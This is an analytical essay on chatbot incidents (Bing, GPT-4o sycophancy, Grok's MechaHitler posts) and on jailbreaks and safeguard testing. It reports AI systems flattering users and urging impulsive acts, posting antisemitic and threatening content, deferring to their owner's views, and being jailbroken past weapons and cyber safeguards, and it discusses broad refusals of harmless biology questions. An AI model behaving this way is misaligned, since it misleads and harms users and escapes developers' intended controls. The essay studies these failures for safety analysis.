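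Users complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering. More seriously, it also urged people towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This worried OpenAI because many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice. The model behaved this way without being tricked into it, whereas in most of the worst Bing and Grok conversations, users were pushing the chatbot.

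The sycophancy incident is also the clearest of the three examples of a model behaving in a way its developer had said in writing it did not want. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

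OpenAI published two accounts of the cause within a few days. In the first, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on 2 May, it said that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. A new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary signal's influence. People sometimes click thumbs-up on an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

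The company did not report testing how much each change contributed on its own. It had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator suspected that the system prompt had caused the model's flattery. According to Fortune, he claimed to have extracted the prompt that accompanied the update, compared it with the one in use after the rollback, and found changes that might explain the flattery. The comparison proves little, though, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt during the crisis to reduce the flattery, so some of the differences he found could have come from that fix.

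OpenAI ran several kinds of tests on the model and has explained what each one missed. Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Safety evaluations mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect flattery of ordinary users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. That test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the answers and the model had learned to please them.

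The remaining check was what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not asked these testers to look for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says testers had instructions to focus on tone and style. Some were still uneasy about the model. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to their concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

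Testing caught a problem, though nobody had identified it as sycophancy, and OpenAI made an ordinary product decision to launch despite the warning. In response, it promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good, to add a test for sycophancy, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

OpenAI watched the first reactions over the weekend and edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. It began the rollback on Monday and carried it out slowly to avoid causing new faults. Users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days, though the prompt edit partly corrected it after the third.

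### Grok, July 2025

Elon Musk had long complained that Grok was too "woke". Tufekci (2025) recounts in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* that, shortly before the incident, he asked his followers on X for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Over the 4 July weekend he announced that Grok had improved significantly. His company, xAI, also published a new line in its system prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. It is disputed whether Musk got something close to what he wanted, but xAI apologised for the result and called it "horrific".

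At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed the code that feeds instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. According to 80,000 Hours' reconstruction of what followed, Polish users noticed first because it was already morning there. Grok had answered their political questions with neutral summaries on Monday, but by Tuesday it was swearing about Polish politicians.

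At about 8 am California time, a fake account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, created to cause outrage, celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Users tagged Grok, which remarked on the Jewish surname and added "every damn time", a stock antisemitic phrase. When someone asked which historical figure would deal with the problem best, it named Adolf Hitler. As screenshots spread, more people prompted Grok to see what else it would post. It went on to deny the Holocaust, call itself MechaHitler and write rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. Stancil counted hundreds of posts about himself, including one that suggested how to break into his home.

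Grok expressed Nazi views in only some conversations. It would praise Hitler when baited, then call him a genocidal monster in the next reply. Mowshowitz noted that it still criticised the Trump administration's cuts to the weather service, and that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the user sent. The private Grok, which people use in its own tab, seems to have behaved normally throughout. Even so, he thought the output was extremely bad.

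By the account that xAI posted late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget reproduces at length, the change had accidentally restored a set of discarded instructions. xAI's engineers looked for the culprits by ablation, which means removing parts of the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes, and settled on three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
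- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

The second line probably did the most damage. xAI found that this line had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. Musk had described the same weakness on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Grok's access to live posts may have made things worse. 80,000 Hours suggests that if Grok searched X while replying, it would have found the viral screenshots of itself praising Hitler, though nobody outside xAI knows how that search worked.

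xAI also stated that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". There are several reasons to doubt this, and they aren't equally strong.

Mowshowitz did not believe that a prompt change alone could have caused the model's behavior. He was confident that adding the published line about politically incorrect claims, which Tufekci also blames, to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing like this. He thought it more likely that xAI had also fine-tuned the model, perhaps badly enough to cause emergent misalignment. But he was writing before xAI disclosed the restored instructions, which included an order to mirror the tone of extremist threads, a much more plausible cause than the published line.

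Over the holiday weekend, before the faulty change, Grok had already posted replies saying that electing more Democrats would be detrimental, and that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and put subversive themes into films. xAI had made a large edit to the prompt at about that time, removing warnings to be cautious about posts on X and search results. The restored instructions can explain the replies during the 16 hours but not the earlier ones.

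xAI may also have changed the model itself. 80,000 Hours found decent evidence that the company had quietly put a new reasoning model behind the X account that same weekend, days before it launched Grok 4. Musk also gave up on repairing Grok through the system prompt a few hours after it returned, because he could not find wording that avoided both MechaHitler and the left-leaning answers he disliked. That is an odd thing to struggle with if the prompt was the whole problem.

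In xAI's favour, the behaviour changed sharply on the night of the update, and the private Grok, which presumably did not receive the restored instructions, stayed normal. The most likely explanation is that the instructions triggered the episode in a model that was unusually easy to set off. xAI's phrase would then be accurate about the trigger but misleading about the model's role.

No public account mentions the change being tested before it went live, and since xAI restored the instructions by accident, it probably wasn't. After an earlier scandal over Grok's prompt, xAI was supposed to have people watching the chatbot around the clock, but it did not notice the problem until the morning. It disabled Grok's text replies at 3:13 pm on 8 July, a little over 16 hours after the change and about seven hours after the Steinberg exchange, and for a while Grok could answer only with pictures.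 According to 80,000 Hours, the engineers still did not know about the faulty update when they disabled the replies, and found it by 10 July at the latest.

Grok's text replies stayed off for about three days. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system around it. Engadget reports that xAI also published the new system prompt. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X and the subject of some of Grok's sexual posts, resigned on 9 July but did not link her departure to the incident. xAI launched Grok 4 that night, on schedule, and new complaints about its answers began within a day or two.

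### The incidents compared

| | Bing Chat | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer wanted | A search assistant | A more intuitive default personality | Less "woke" answers, still well substantiated |
| What users got | Threats, insults, declarations of love | Flattery, encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | Praise of Hitler, Holocaust denial, rape fantasies |
| The company's explanation | Long conversations; a tendency to copy the user's tone | New rewards and other changes that together weakened a check on sycophancy | Accidental return of old instructions |
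| Still uncertain | Whether Microsoft skipped RLHF | How much each change contributed | Whether a new or retrained model contributed |
| Did testing catch it? | No, though a user in India had apparently complained months earlier | Some testers were uneasy, but OpenAI launched on good numbers | No known test; overnight monitoring missed it |
| How it ended | Limits on conversation length | System prompt edit, then full rollback | Text replies switched off, instructions removed |
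| How long it took | Ten days from announcement to limits | About five days from first release to full rollback | 16 hours to switch off, about three days to return |

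## Whether a misbehaving chatbot is out of its developer's control

The argument's first premise is that the developer did not want the behaviour and failed to prevent it. Some critics reply that the user, not the developer, controls a jailbroken chatbot. Others think Grok behaved roughly as its owner wanted.

### Jailbreaks as control by the user

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control" on the AI Optimists website in 2023. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which Steven Byrnes disputes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Their main reason is that developers have access to an AI system that nobody has to a human mind. A developer can read every weight and adjust it directly, choose everything the system sees, and reset its memory to run the same experiment again. Parents and teachers have much cruder tools, and most children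 still grow up reasonably decent.

Pope and Belrose saw jailbreaks as a method of controlling AI rather than a sign of trouble, since a person types some words and the model does what that person wants. Pope had earlier compared the process to a game of ping-pong. A developer trains a model never to insult people, a user finds a prompt that makes it insult people, the developer trains against that prompt, and the user writes another. One popular jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", had reached its eleventh version. The model usually follows whoever influenced it last. In Pope's view, concluding from this that AI is inherently hard to control is like watching a ping-pong match and concluding that something inside the ball makes it turn around.

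A ping-pong player expects the ball to come back, but a developer who trains a model not to insult people wants it to stay that way. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, argued that the developer had failed, because it wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever anyone typed, and a little pressure was enough to make the model say them. He agreed that the user had succeeded. He also thought jailbreaks partly exploit habits left over from pretraining, such as writing whatever might plausibly appear on a web page, and that removing those habits is part of the developer's job.

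Pope and Belrose were mainly asking whether AI might escape human control altogether, and for that question it matters that a person has to carry out the jailbreak. Others who took their side in the discussion wanted people to separate misuse, in which a person gets a system to do something harmful, from misalignment, in which the system's own aims are the problem. But the argument's premise is about whether developers have control. If a bank vault opens for anyone who knows a certain knock, the bank has lost control of it, even though burglars can open it whenever they like.

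The objection does limit what a jailbreak can be evidence for. A superhuman system that obeyed whoever spoke to it last would be extremely dangerous, but the danger would come from the people giving it orders. Restricting who could use it would help a lot, but would do little about a system with harmful aims of its own.

Some pessimists reject the jailbreak argument. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, wrote that it "is not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning people who worry about human extinction. He had expected developers to be able to shape systems below a certain level of capability, and thought their success there was little evidence about systems above it. But Alexander's essay had relied heavily on jailbreaks a year earlier, and MIRI counts them as evidence in its 2026 memo, so Pope and Belrose were answering an argument that people do make.

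Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar defend the developers on other grounds in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They argue that a chatbot's training is meant to protect ordinary users from accidents, and should be judged by that rather than by whether it stops determined users. By that standard, they consider RLHF a great success. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 would produce offensive stereotypes if someone merely typed "Two Muslims walked into a". A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. After RLHF, people mostly had to work to get such output. The essay calls it "silly" to blame the developer when a chatbot insults someone who has tricked it into doing so.

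Narayanan and colleagues argue that how well a chatbot resists attack depends on who is attacking. In their view, model training is useless against anyone with even a small budget, because they can pay someone to fine-tune the safeguards out of a model with public weights. Against a teenager who wants a few dozen bullying messages, training is one of several defences, since the company can also scan for known attack strings and block the user. Narayanan and colleagues therefore compare a plain chatbot's lapses with those of content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little harm. They would compare the lapses of a chatbot that can read someone's email with failures of software security, because one malicious message could be enough to steal personal data.

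This is a good defence of chatbots as products, but Narayanan and colleagues also advise against relying on model alignment to prevent catastrophes unless there are fundamental breakthroughs, which is close to what Alexander and MIRI say. Narayanan and colleagues prefer a different remedy, however. They think people with harmful intentions will have unaligned models whatever the companies do, so they would rather defend the likely targets, such as social media and software.

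Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions in a follow-up, *AI safety is not a model property*. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and a model should refuse to produce it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding product. When the content itself is harmful, a successful jailbreak is a serious failure by the developer, however hard the user had to work. It matters much less if a user gets a chatbot to insult him after hours of trying.

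### Grok and its owner's politics

X user James Medlock told Yudkowsky that Grok's MechaHitler episode was a success for alignment, embarrassing only because it showed Musk's views undisguised. Yudkowsky called this "over-cynical" and said X had immediately removed Grok's ability to post, according to the exchange Mowshowitz reproduces. Grok actually kept posting for hours, but Mowshowitz seems right that Musk would have prevented the episode if he had seen it coming.

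Jezebel's *Grok's Nazi Turn Was a Feature, Not a Bug* argues that tools like Grok are doing what their makers built them to do, which is to launder the ideology of people in power. It says that Musk gutted Twitter's content moderation and reinstated far-right extremists after buying the company, and that Grok then drew on what people posted there. Musk may have created the conditions for Grok to praise Hitler, which would make him responsible for it. But it doesn't follow that he wanted this to happen, and the article gives no evidence that anyone at xAI did.

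In *Grok, Is This True?*, the philosopher Kreuder (2025) notes that a few extra lines in a prompt seem to have changed Grok's output enormously, and that many people on X use Grok to check facts. He uses the idea of republican freedom, according to which people are unfree if their prospects depend on someone else's whims, even if that person never interferes. His example is a student whose tuition is a gift from a rich and vengeful uncle. Kreuder argues that users who rely on a chatbot are in a similar position, because its owner could change the prompt at any moment.

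That worry would be reasonable even if the Hitler posts were a complete accident. But the effect of a few lines of instructions is ambiguous evidence of control. They changed Grok's behavior a lot, but xAI's engineers had to remove instructions one at a time to find out which ones had caused the change.

There is better evidence that Musk could sometimes get what he asked for. According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. This was successful steering, and critics who worry about who controls chatbots are right to cite it.

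The New York Times tested whether such fixes added up to a general shift by putting 41 political questions to versions of Grok from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok without xAI's public instructions was more neutral, which suggests that those instructions caused much of the slant.

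Musk wanted Grok to be less "woke", so the third of its answers that moved left is hard to explain as the result of his instructions. In a February post quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, he had already complained that "woke" views were "tough to remove" because the internet contained so much of that material. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok was the most left-wing on contentious political questions of the major models released by late summer 2025. This doesn't contradict the New York Times, which compared Grok only with its own earlier versions.

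Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote on X that it is hard to make a model trained with RLHF even centrist. A developer can prompt it to take other positions, but the prompt conflicts with the model's ingrained style and worldview, and the model becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". He thought the proper method was careful fine-tuning on thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions. If Roon is right, a developer who wanted a conservative chatbot could build one with enough care, and Musk was trying to do it with too little effort.

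Some of Grok's answers followed its owner's views, apparently without anyone having asked for this. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what Musk or the company had said. According to the statement that Willison reproduces, it did this "to align itself with the company". xAI called this a problem and added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. Grok also produced things that no owner would order, even if the company minded only the embarrassment in this case. Shortly before the Hitler posts, it wrote about interactions with Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk.

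It is therefore hard to tell from a political slant whether anybody chose it. Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, introduces Ohio's governor as "a longstanding pro-life advocate" in a sentence about his signing an abortion law, where Wikipedia's wording is neutral. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) starts from that example and considers party favouritism, exaggeration of ideological differences and Musk's own politics as possible causes of such slants. Only the last would fit Medlock's account. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators. Here too, a company might have ordered that, or the model might have picked it up in training.

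### Which failures count

Both objections are right about some incidents and wrong about others. The table sorts four kinds of misbehaviour by the four senses of control.

| | Steering typical behaviour | Guaranteeing behaviour on every input | Stopping or undoing | Understanding what training produced | Can the argument count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur that a user coaxed out | Intact | Failed | Intact | Little evidence either way | Only as a missing guarantee |
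| An unprompted threat | Failed, if it happens often enough | Failed | Intact | Failed, if it surprised the developer | Yes |
| An answer that follows the owner's politics | Worked, if he asked for it | Not tested | Intact | Failed, if nobody expected it | Only if nobody asked for it |
| An accidental side effect of a wanted change | Partly failed | Failed | Intact | Failed | Yes |

The stopping column is the same throughout because each of these companies could withdraw its chatbot. It is wrong to say that any of these chatbots was "out of control" in the sense that its developer could not stop it.

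The less pressure it takes to get a slur from a chatbot, the stronger the evidence that its developer lacks control. Marks's point was that racist output took only a little pressure, and a developer whose model produces it after one odd sentence has less control than one whose model does so only after a week of attempts. The methods that make a model behave well may also help an attacker. *The AI Alignment Paradox* argues that "more virtuous AI is more easily made vicious", for example by someone who can alter the model's internal state to make it answer an innocent question badly. If so, better steering would make good behavior harder to guarantee. But that can't be the only effect of better steering, since most of the older jailbreaks now fail on many models.

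A single conversation can contain both coaxed and unprompted answers. *The AI Alignment Paradox* describes Roose as having goaded Bing into an evil persona through prolonged and insistent prompting. That is a fair account of how he got the list of destructive acts, since he had asked about a shadow self, but it is less fair to blame him for the declaration of love, because he had only asked for a secret.

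The user who wanted to see *Avatar 2* is a better example of an unprompted failure, since he only argued about the date, and people argue with software all the time. By the standard of Narayanan and colleagues, RLHF should prevent this kind of accident. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how often ordinary conversations turned nasty, and the rate can't be worked out from screenshots. If it was one in a million, Microsoft was steering Bing's typical behaviour quite well but couldn't guarantee good behaviour every time. Microsoft's surprise shows a lack of understanding whatever the rate was.

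If the fertility answer shows Musk's power over the chatbot, as his critics can argue, it can't also show that xAI had lost control. Pessimists can instead cite the answers that moved left, which went against what Musk had publicly said he wanted and came from ordinary survey questions, without anyone baiting the chatbot. These answers show only a mild failure to steer the chatbot, but they are clearer evidence of such a failure than the Hitler posts.

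GPT-4o's flattery is the clearest side effect. Neither objection applies to it, because no user had to coax it out and OpenAI did not want it. OpenAI did manage to change the model's personality, so its steering failed only partly.

Grok's posts of 8 July were also mostly a side effect, though users did some coaxing. xAI explained, in a statement Willison also reproduces, that its instructions had led Grok to "ignore its core values" in order to be engaging. The name MechaHitler seems to have come up when a user offered Grok a choice between that and an antisemitic alternative. Anna Salamon, another commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it unfair to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Mowshowitz thought that wording was only a slight stretch, and wrote that it wasn't much of a trick and no other language model would have fallen for it. The episode can therefore support the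 argument as a failure of steering by xAI, but if he is right about the other models, it is weaker evidence about other developers.

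## Whether the failures come from low effort

The argument's second premise is that chatbot failures show the limits of the methods, not just of one company's effort. The obvious reply is that the companies weren't trying very hard and had little reason to. When a chatbot insults someone, its developer apologises and carries on. Preventing the last few insults would cost money, delay releases and make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, so a sensible company accepts some embarrassment. Airlines lose suitcases every day, and passengers don't conclude that the airlines can't fly safely. On this view, Grok's praise of Hitler is evidence of how much xAI would spend to avoid a scandal, but almost no evidence of what xAI could do if a mistake would kill people.

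If this reply is right, developers work much harder to prevent dangerous answers than offensive ones, and the extra work makes dangerous answers less common. People can already check both predictions.

### The "skill issue" reading of Grok

The reply that the failures come from low effort fits Grok better than it fits the other incidents. xAI apparently deployed the faulty instructions without testing them, and Mowshowitz thought that even on the most generous account it should have tested its changes first. xAI could have used Roon's method of careful fine-tuning, but Mowshowitz suspected that it had taken the far easier route of trying to "bring anvils down on Grok's head".

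Mowshowitz calls the failure a "skill issue", gamers' slang for blaming the player and not the game. He mostly expects the people who lacked the skill to go on lacking it, though some people take the phrase to mean that somebody will learn it. Companies usually make avoidable mistakes for a reason, such as what they pay people to work on, and fixing the mistake leaves that reason in place. Yudkowsky ended his joke about training on unfiltered sewage by remarking that nobody gets $100 million offers for figuring out how to filter it.

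On either reading, the episode supports the argument from carelessness, not the second premise. To defend that premise, pessimists need cases where developers tried hard and still failed. GPT-4o's flattery got through several kinds of testing, but none of them checked for flattery.

### Redwood's story filter

Redwood Research's experiment is a cleaner case, because the researchers deliberately treated a harmless fault as a catastrophe. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it write one more in which nobody got hurt. They trained a second model, a classifier, to score each proposed sentence for injury, and the system kept proposing sentences until one passed. They did not train the story-writing model to avoid violence.

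Redwood first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages. It then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. The contractors then looked for further misses using software that sped up the search.

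After the three rounds, the classifier was about twice as hard to fool. Contractors using the software took 26 minutes on average to find a miss, up from 13, and without it they took 44 minutes, up from 20. The remaining misses also tended to be milder. In small samples, the worst passage that fooled the original classifier involved a lost hand, while the worst that fooled the final one implied that a character's father was already dead. But Redwood's own researchers could still get more blatant injuries past the classifier, so how mild the misses were depended partly on who was attacking.

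Alexander's estimate that each halving of the failure rate takes 6,000 examples came from this project. The rate that halved was how quickly people found misses when they were looking for them. On ordinary passages, Redwood measured no improvement. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages, and the later versions missed 2 or 3. They all missed so few because Redwood had made them strict enough to also reject about a quarter of harmless passages, though raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. The test could not have reliably detected a small improvement, since the difference between two misses and three could easily be chance.

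Ziegler and colleagues used a small classifier and thought a larger one would make far fewer mistakes. They still expected a larger one to leave them in much the same position, because the best models of the time also missed many things that people understand.

### What repeated halving buys

Alexander's guess about repeated halving leaves out how much effort each halving would take. Suppose a chatbot starts by giving a forbidden answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and each round of training halves that rate. After *n* rounds, the rate is 1 in 1,000 × 2ⁿ.

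| Rounds | Failure rate | Failures in a billion conversations | Total cost if every round costs the same | Total cost if each round costs twice the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | About 1 in a million | About 1,000 | 10 | About 1,000 |
| 20 | About 1 in a billion | About 1 | 20 | About 1 million |
| 30 | About 1 in a trillion | About 0.001 | 30 | About 1 billion |

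If every round takes the same amount of work, the optimists have a good case, because twenty rounds is not many and a rich company could afford thirty. But developers need failures to train on, and these get harder to find as the model improves. Redwood's contractors took twice as long per example by the end. Suppose each round needs 6,000 examples, and each example takes 13 minutes to find in the first round and twice as long in every round after that. The first round takes 1,300 hours. Ten rounds take about 1.3 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 670 people, and twenty rounds take a year's work for about 680,000 people. Automated attackers would cut these figures enormously, and nobody knows whether the failure rate would keep halving so regularly. But as long as the search time doubles, each new round takes slightly longer than all the earlier rounds together.

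Checking the result also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million randomly chosen conversations without a single failure, and a person or program has to judge every one correctly.

All this treats conversations as random draws, which is reasonable for accidents but not for attackers, who can reuse and share any wording that works. A failure rate of one in a million might protect nearly everyone who never meant to misuse a chatbot but hardly slow down someone searching for a way around its safeguards. People who test safeguards against attackers therefore tend to measure how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole range of forbidden requests.

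### Safeguards against help with weapons

Anthropic guards its models with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, including those about biological and chemical weapons. In the test for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that pays people to find security flaws. Attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous, and getting an answer to only one was not enough. The classifiers withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attack (range 3,242 to 7,417), though the estimate may be too high because it relies on the attackers' own reports. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested newer classifiers with eight questions, and counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's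 answer.

Outsiders have tested several companies' safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's biology safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours to defeat and required a new universal jailbreak.

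The institute's other findings fit the low-effort reply closely. It found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation, and concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much work the company had put in. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute gives the example of a model that his team took about five hours to break on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Part of that gap may come from the subject, since the institute suspects that topics with fewer harmless uses are easier to guard.

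On the other hand, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It expected novices to need far longer than seven hours, but seven hours is a day's work for a professional. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

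In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), a study for the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks against four companies' flagship models. They built 1,500 attacks from known techniques, 1,000 combined at random and 500 put together by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, from biology to hacking. None of the attacks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding one by random search would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000, if one exists.

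GPT-5.5 also withstood the attacks in these tests. OpenAI's updates may be part of the reason, but Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, as a skilled human attacker would. Their results therefore show that high effort defeats attacks that don't adapt, while the institute's results show that it had not yet defeated expert attacks.

Fable 5 is probably the best-documented case of a company trying as hard as it could. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch. The model came out on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance,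 to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. According to the company, government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". As of September, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version.

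Much of this strength came from refusing many requests. Biology is hard to police because dangerous and useful work overlap. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%, but Fable 5 still did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design. Redwood's classifier had likewise achieved its reliability by rejecting a quarter of harmless passages.

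A developer can do this when it can recognise the dangerous subject and refusing it is acceptable. It can't do this for flattery, which may turn up in a conversation about anything. The classifiers also don't change what the underlying model would do without them. The weapons safeguards are thus good evidence that effort can make one kind of output rare and hard to obtain, but weaker evidence that it could have prevented what happened to GPT-4o.

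The second premise is therefore false if it means that developers could not have done much better than they did with Grok or Bing, but it holds if it means that present methods cannot guarantee behaviour on every input. Companies have now tried hard to provide that guarantee in a few areas, and testers have still found ways around their safeguards.

### Whether higher stakes bring more effort

The low-effort reply also implies that companies will try hard when the danger is serious. Some have, but in FAR.AI's tests the other two models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did badly on the same dangerous subjects. Of the 500 attacks that experts had assembled, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, and finding one for hacking with Grok cost $24. All of the weaknesses were of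 known types that other companies were already defending against. FAR.AI wrote that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", which agrees with the low-effort reply but is not very reassuring.

A year after MechaHitler, xAI had the weakest safeguards of the four, which fits Mowshowitz's pessimistic reading. It had improved in biology, where experts found ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but none in 500 attacks on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model was about as easy to break as the old one, or easier. Gemini's result is harder to blame on a lack of skill, since Google has plenty of money and able engineers.

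Companies may underinvest even when they understand the danger. Delaying a release is certain to hurt the company right away, whereas any one release is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and most of the damage would fall on other people. Anthropic estimated that perfecting Fable 5's biology safeguards before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and released it with the broad block instead. At launch, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Much of the burden of that hurry fell on biology users, whose questions were refused. A less scrupulous company could have met the same launch date by blocking less. Even good safeguards protect only while they are running, and developers have switched them off for some tests of agents. Alexander worried on Astral Codex Ten in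 2022 that OpenAI had no incentive to change its strategy until it started failing.

80,000 Hours argues that the more reckless one company is, the more incentive its competitors have to be reckless too. It does not measure this effect. The gap between Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 shows that the effect is not overwhelming, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept much stronger safeguards than their rivals while competing with them.

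The least careful developer also matters because someone whom one chatbot refuses can try the next, so protection against misuse is about as good as the safeguards on the least protected model capable enough to help. Models with public weights make this worse, because their safeguards are easy to remove. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements show that leading models of this kind now perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on the best closed models still give governments and likely victims that much time to prepare.

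An attacker who wants to misuse AI needs only one weak model that is good enough for the job, but a careless company cannot lose control of a superhuman system unless it can build one. A gap of a few months suggests that it might build one soon after the leading companies do, unless they use their own systems to pull away. Pessimists therefore have good reason to worry about the outcome even if the low-effort reply is entirely correct, but their worry is then about who builds the system rather than whether anyone knows how to control it.

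## What quick repairs show

Microsoft took ten days to rein in Bing Chat, OpenAI took about five to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, and xAI took less than one to switch off Grok's text replies. An optimist can fairly argue that this is all the control anyone could want, because each developer stopped its chatbot's misbehavior when it wanted to.

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should" (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025).

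Karnofsky also thought such changes straightforward, but he warned of false reassurance. He didn't explain why, but the reason is probably that a threatening chatbot is the only sign most people see that its developer doesn't fully understand what it built. A repair removes that sign, and with it much of the pressure to look for the cause, even if the cause remains. When pessimists say that quick repairs do not remove the problem, they mean the cause, and some repairs get closer to it than others.

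### Five kinds of repair

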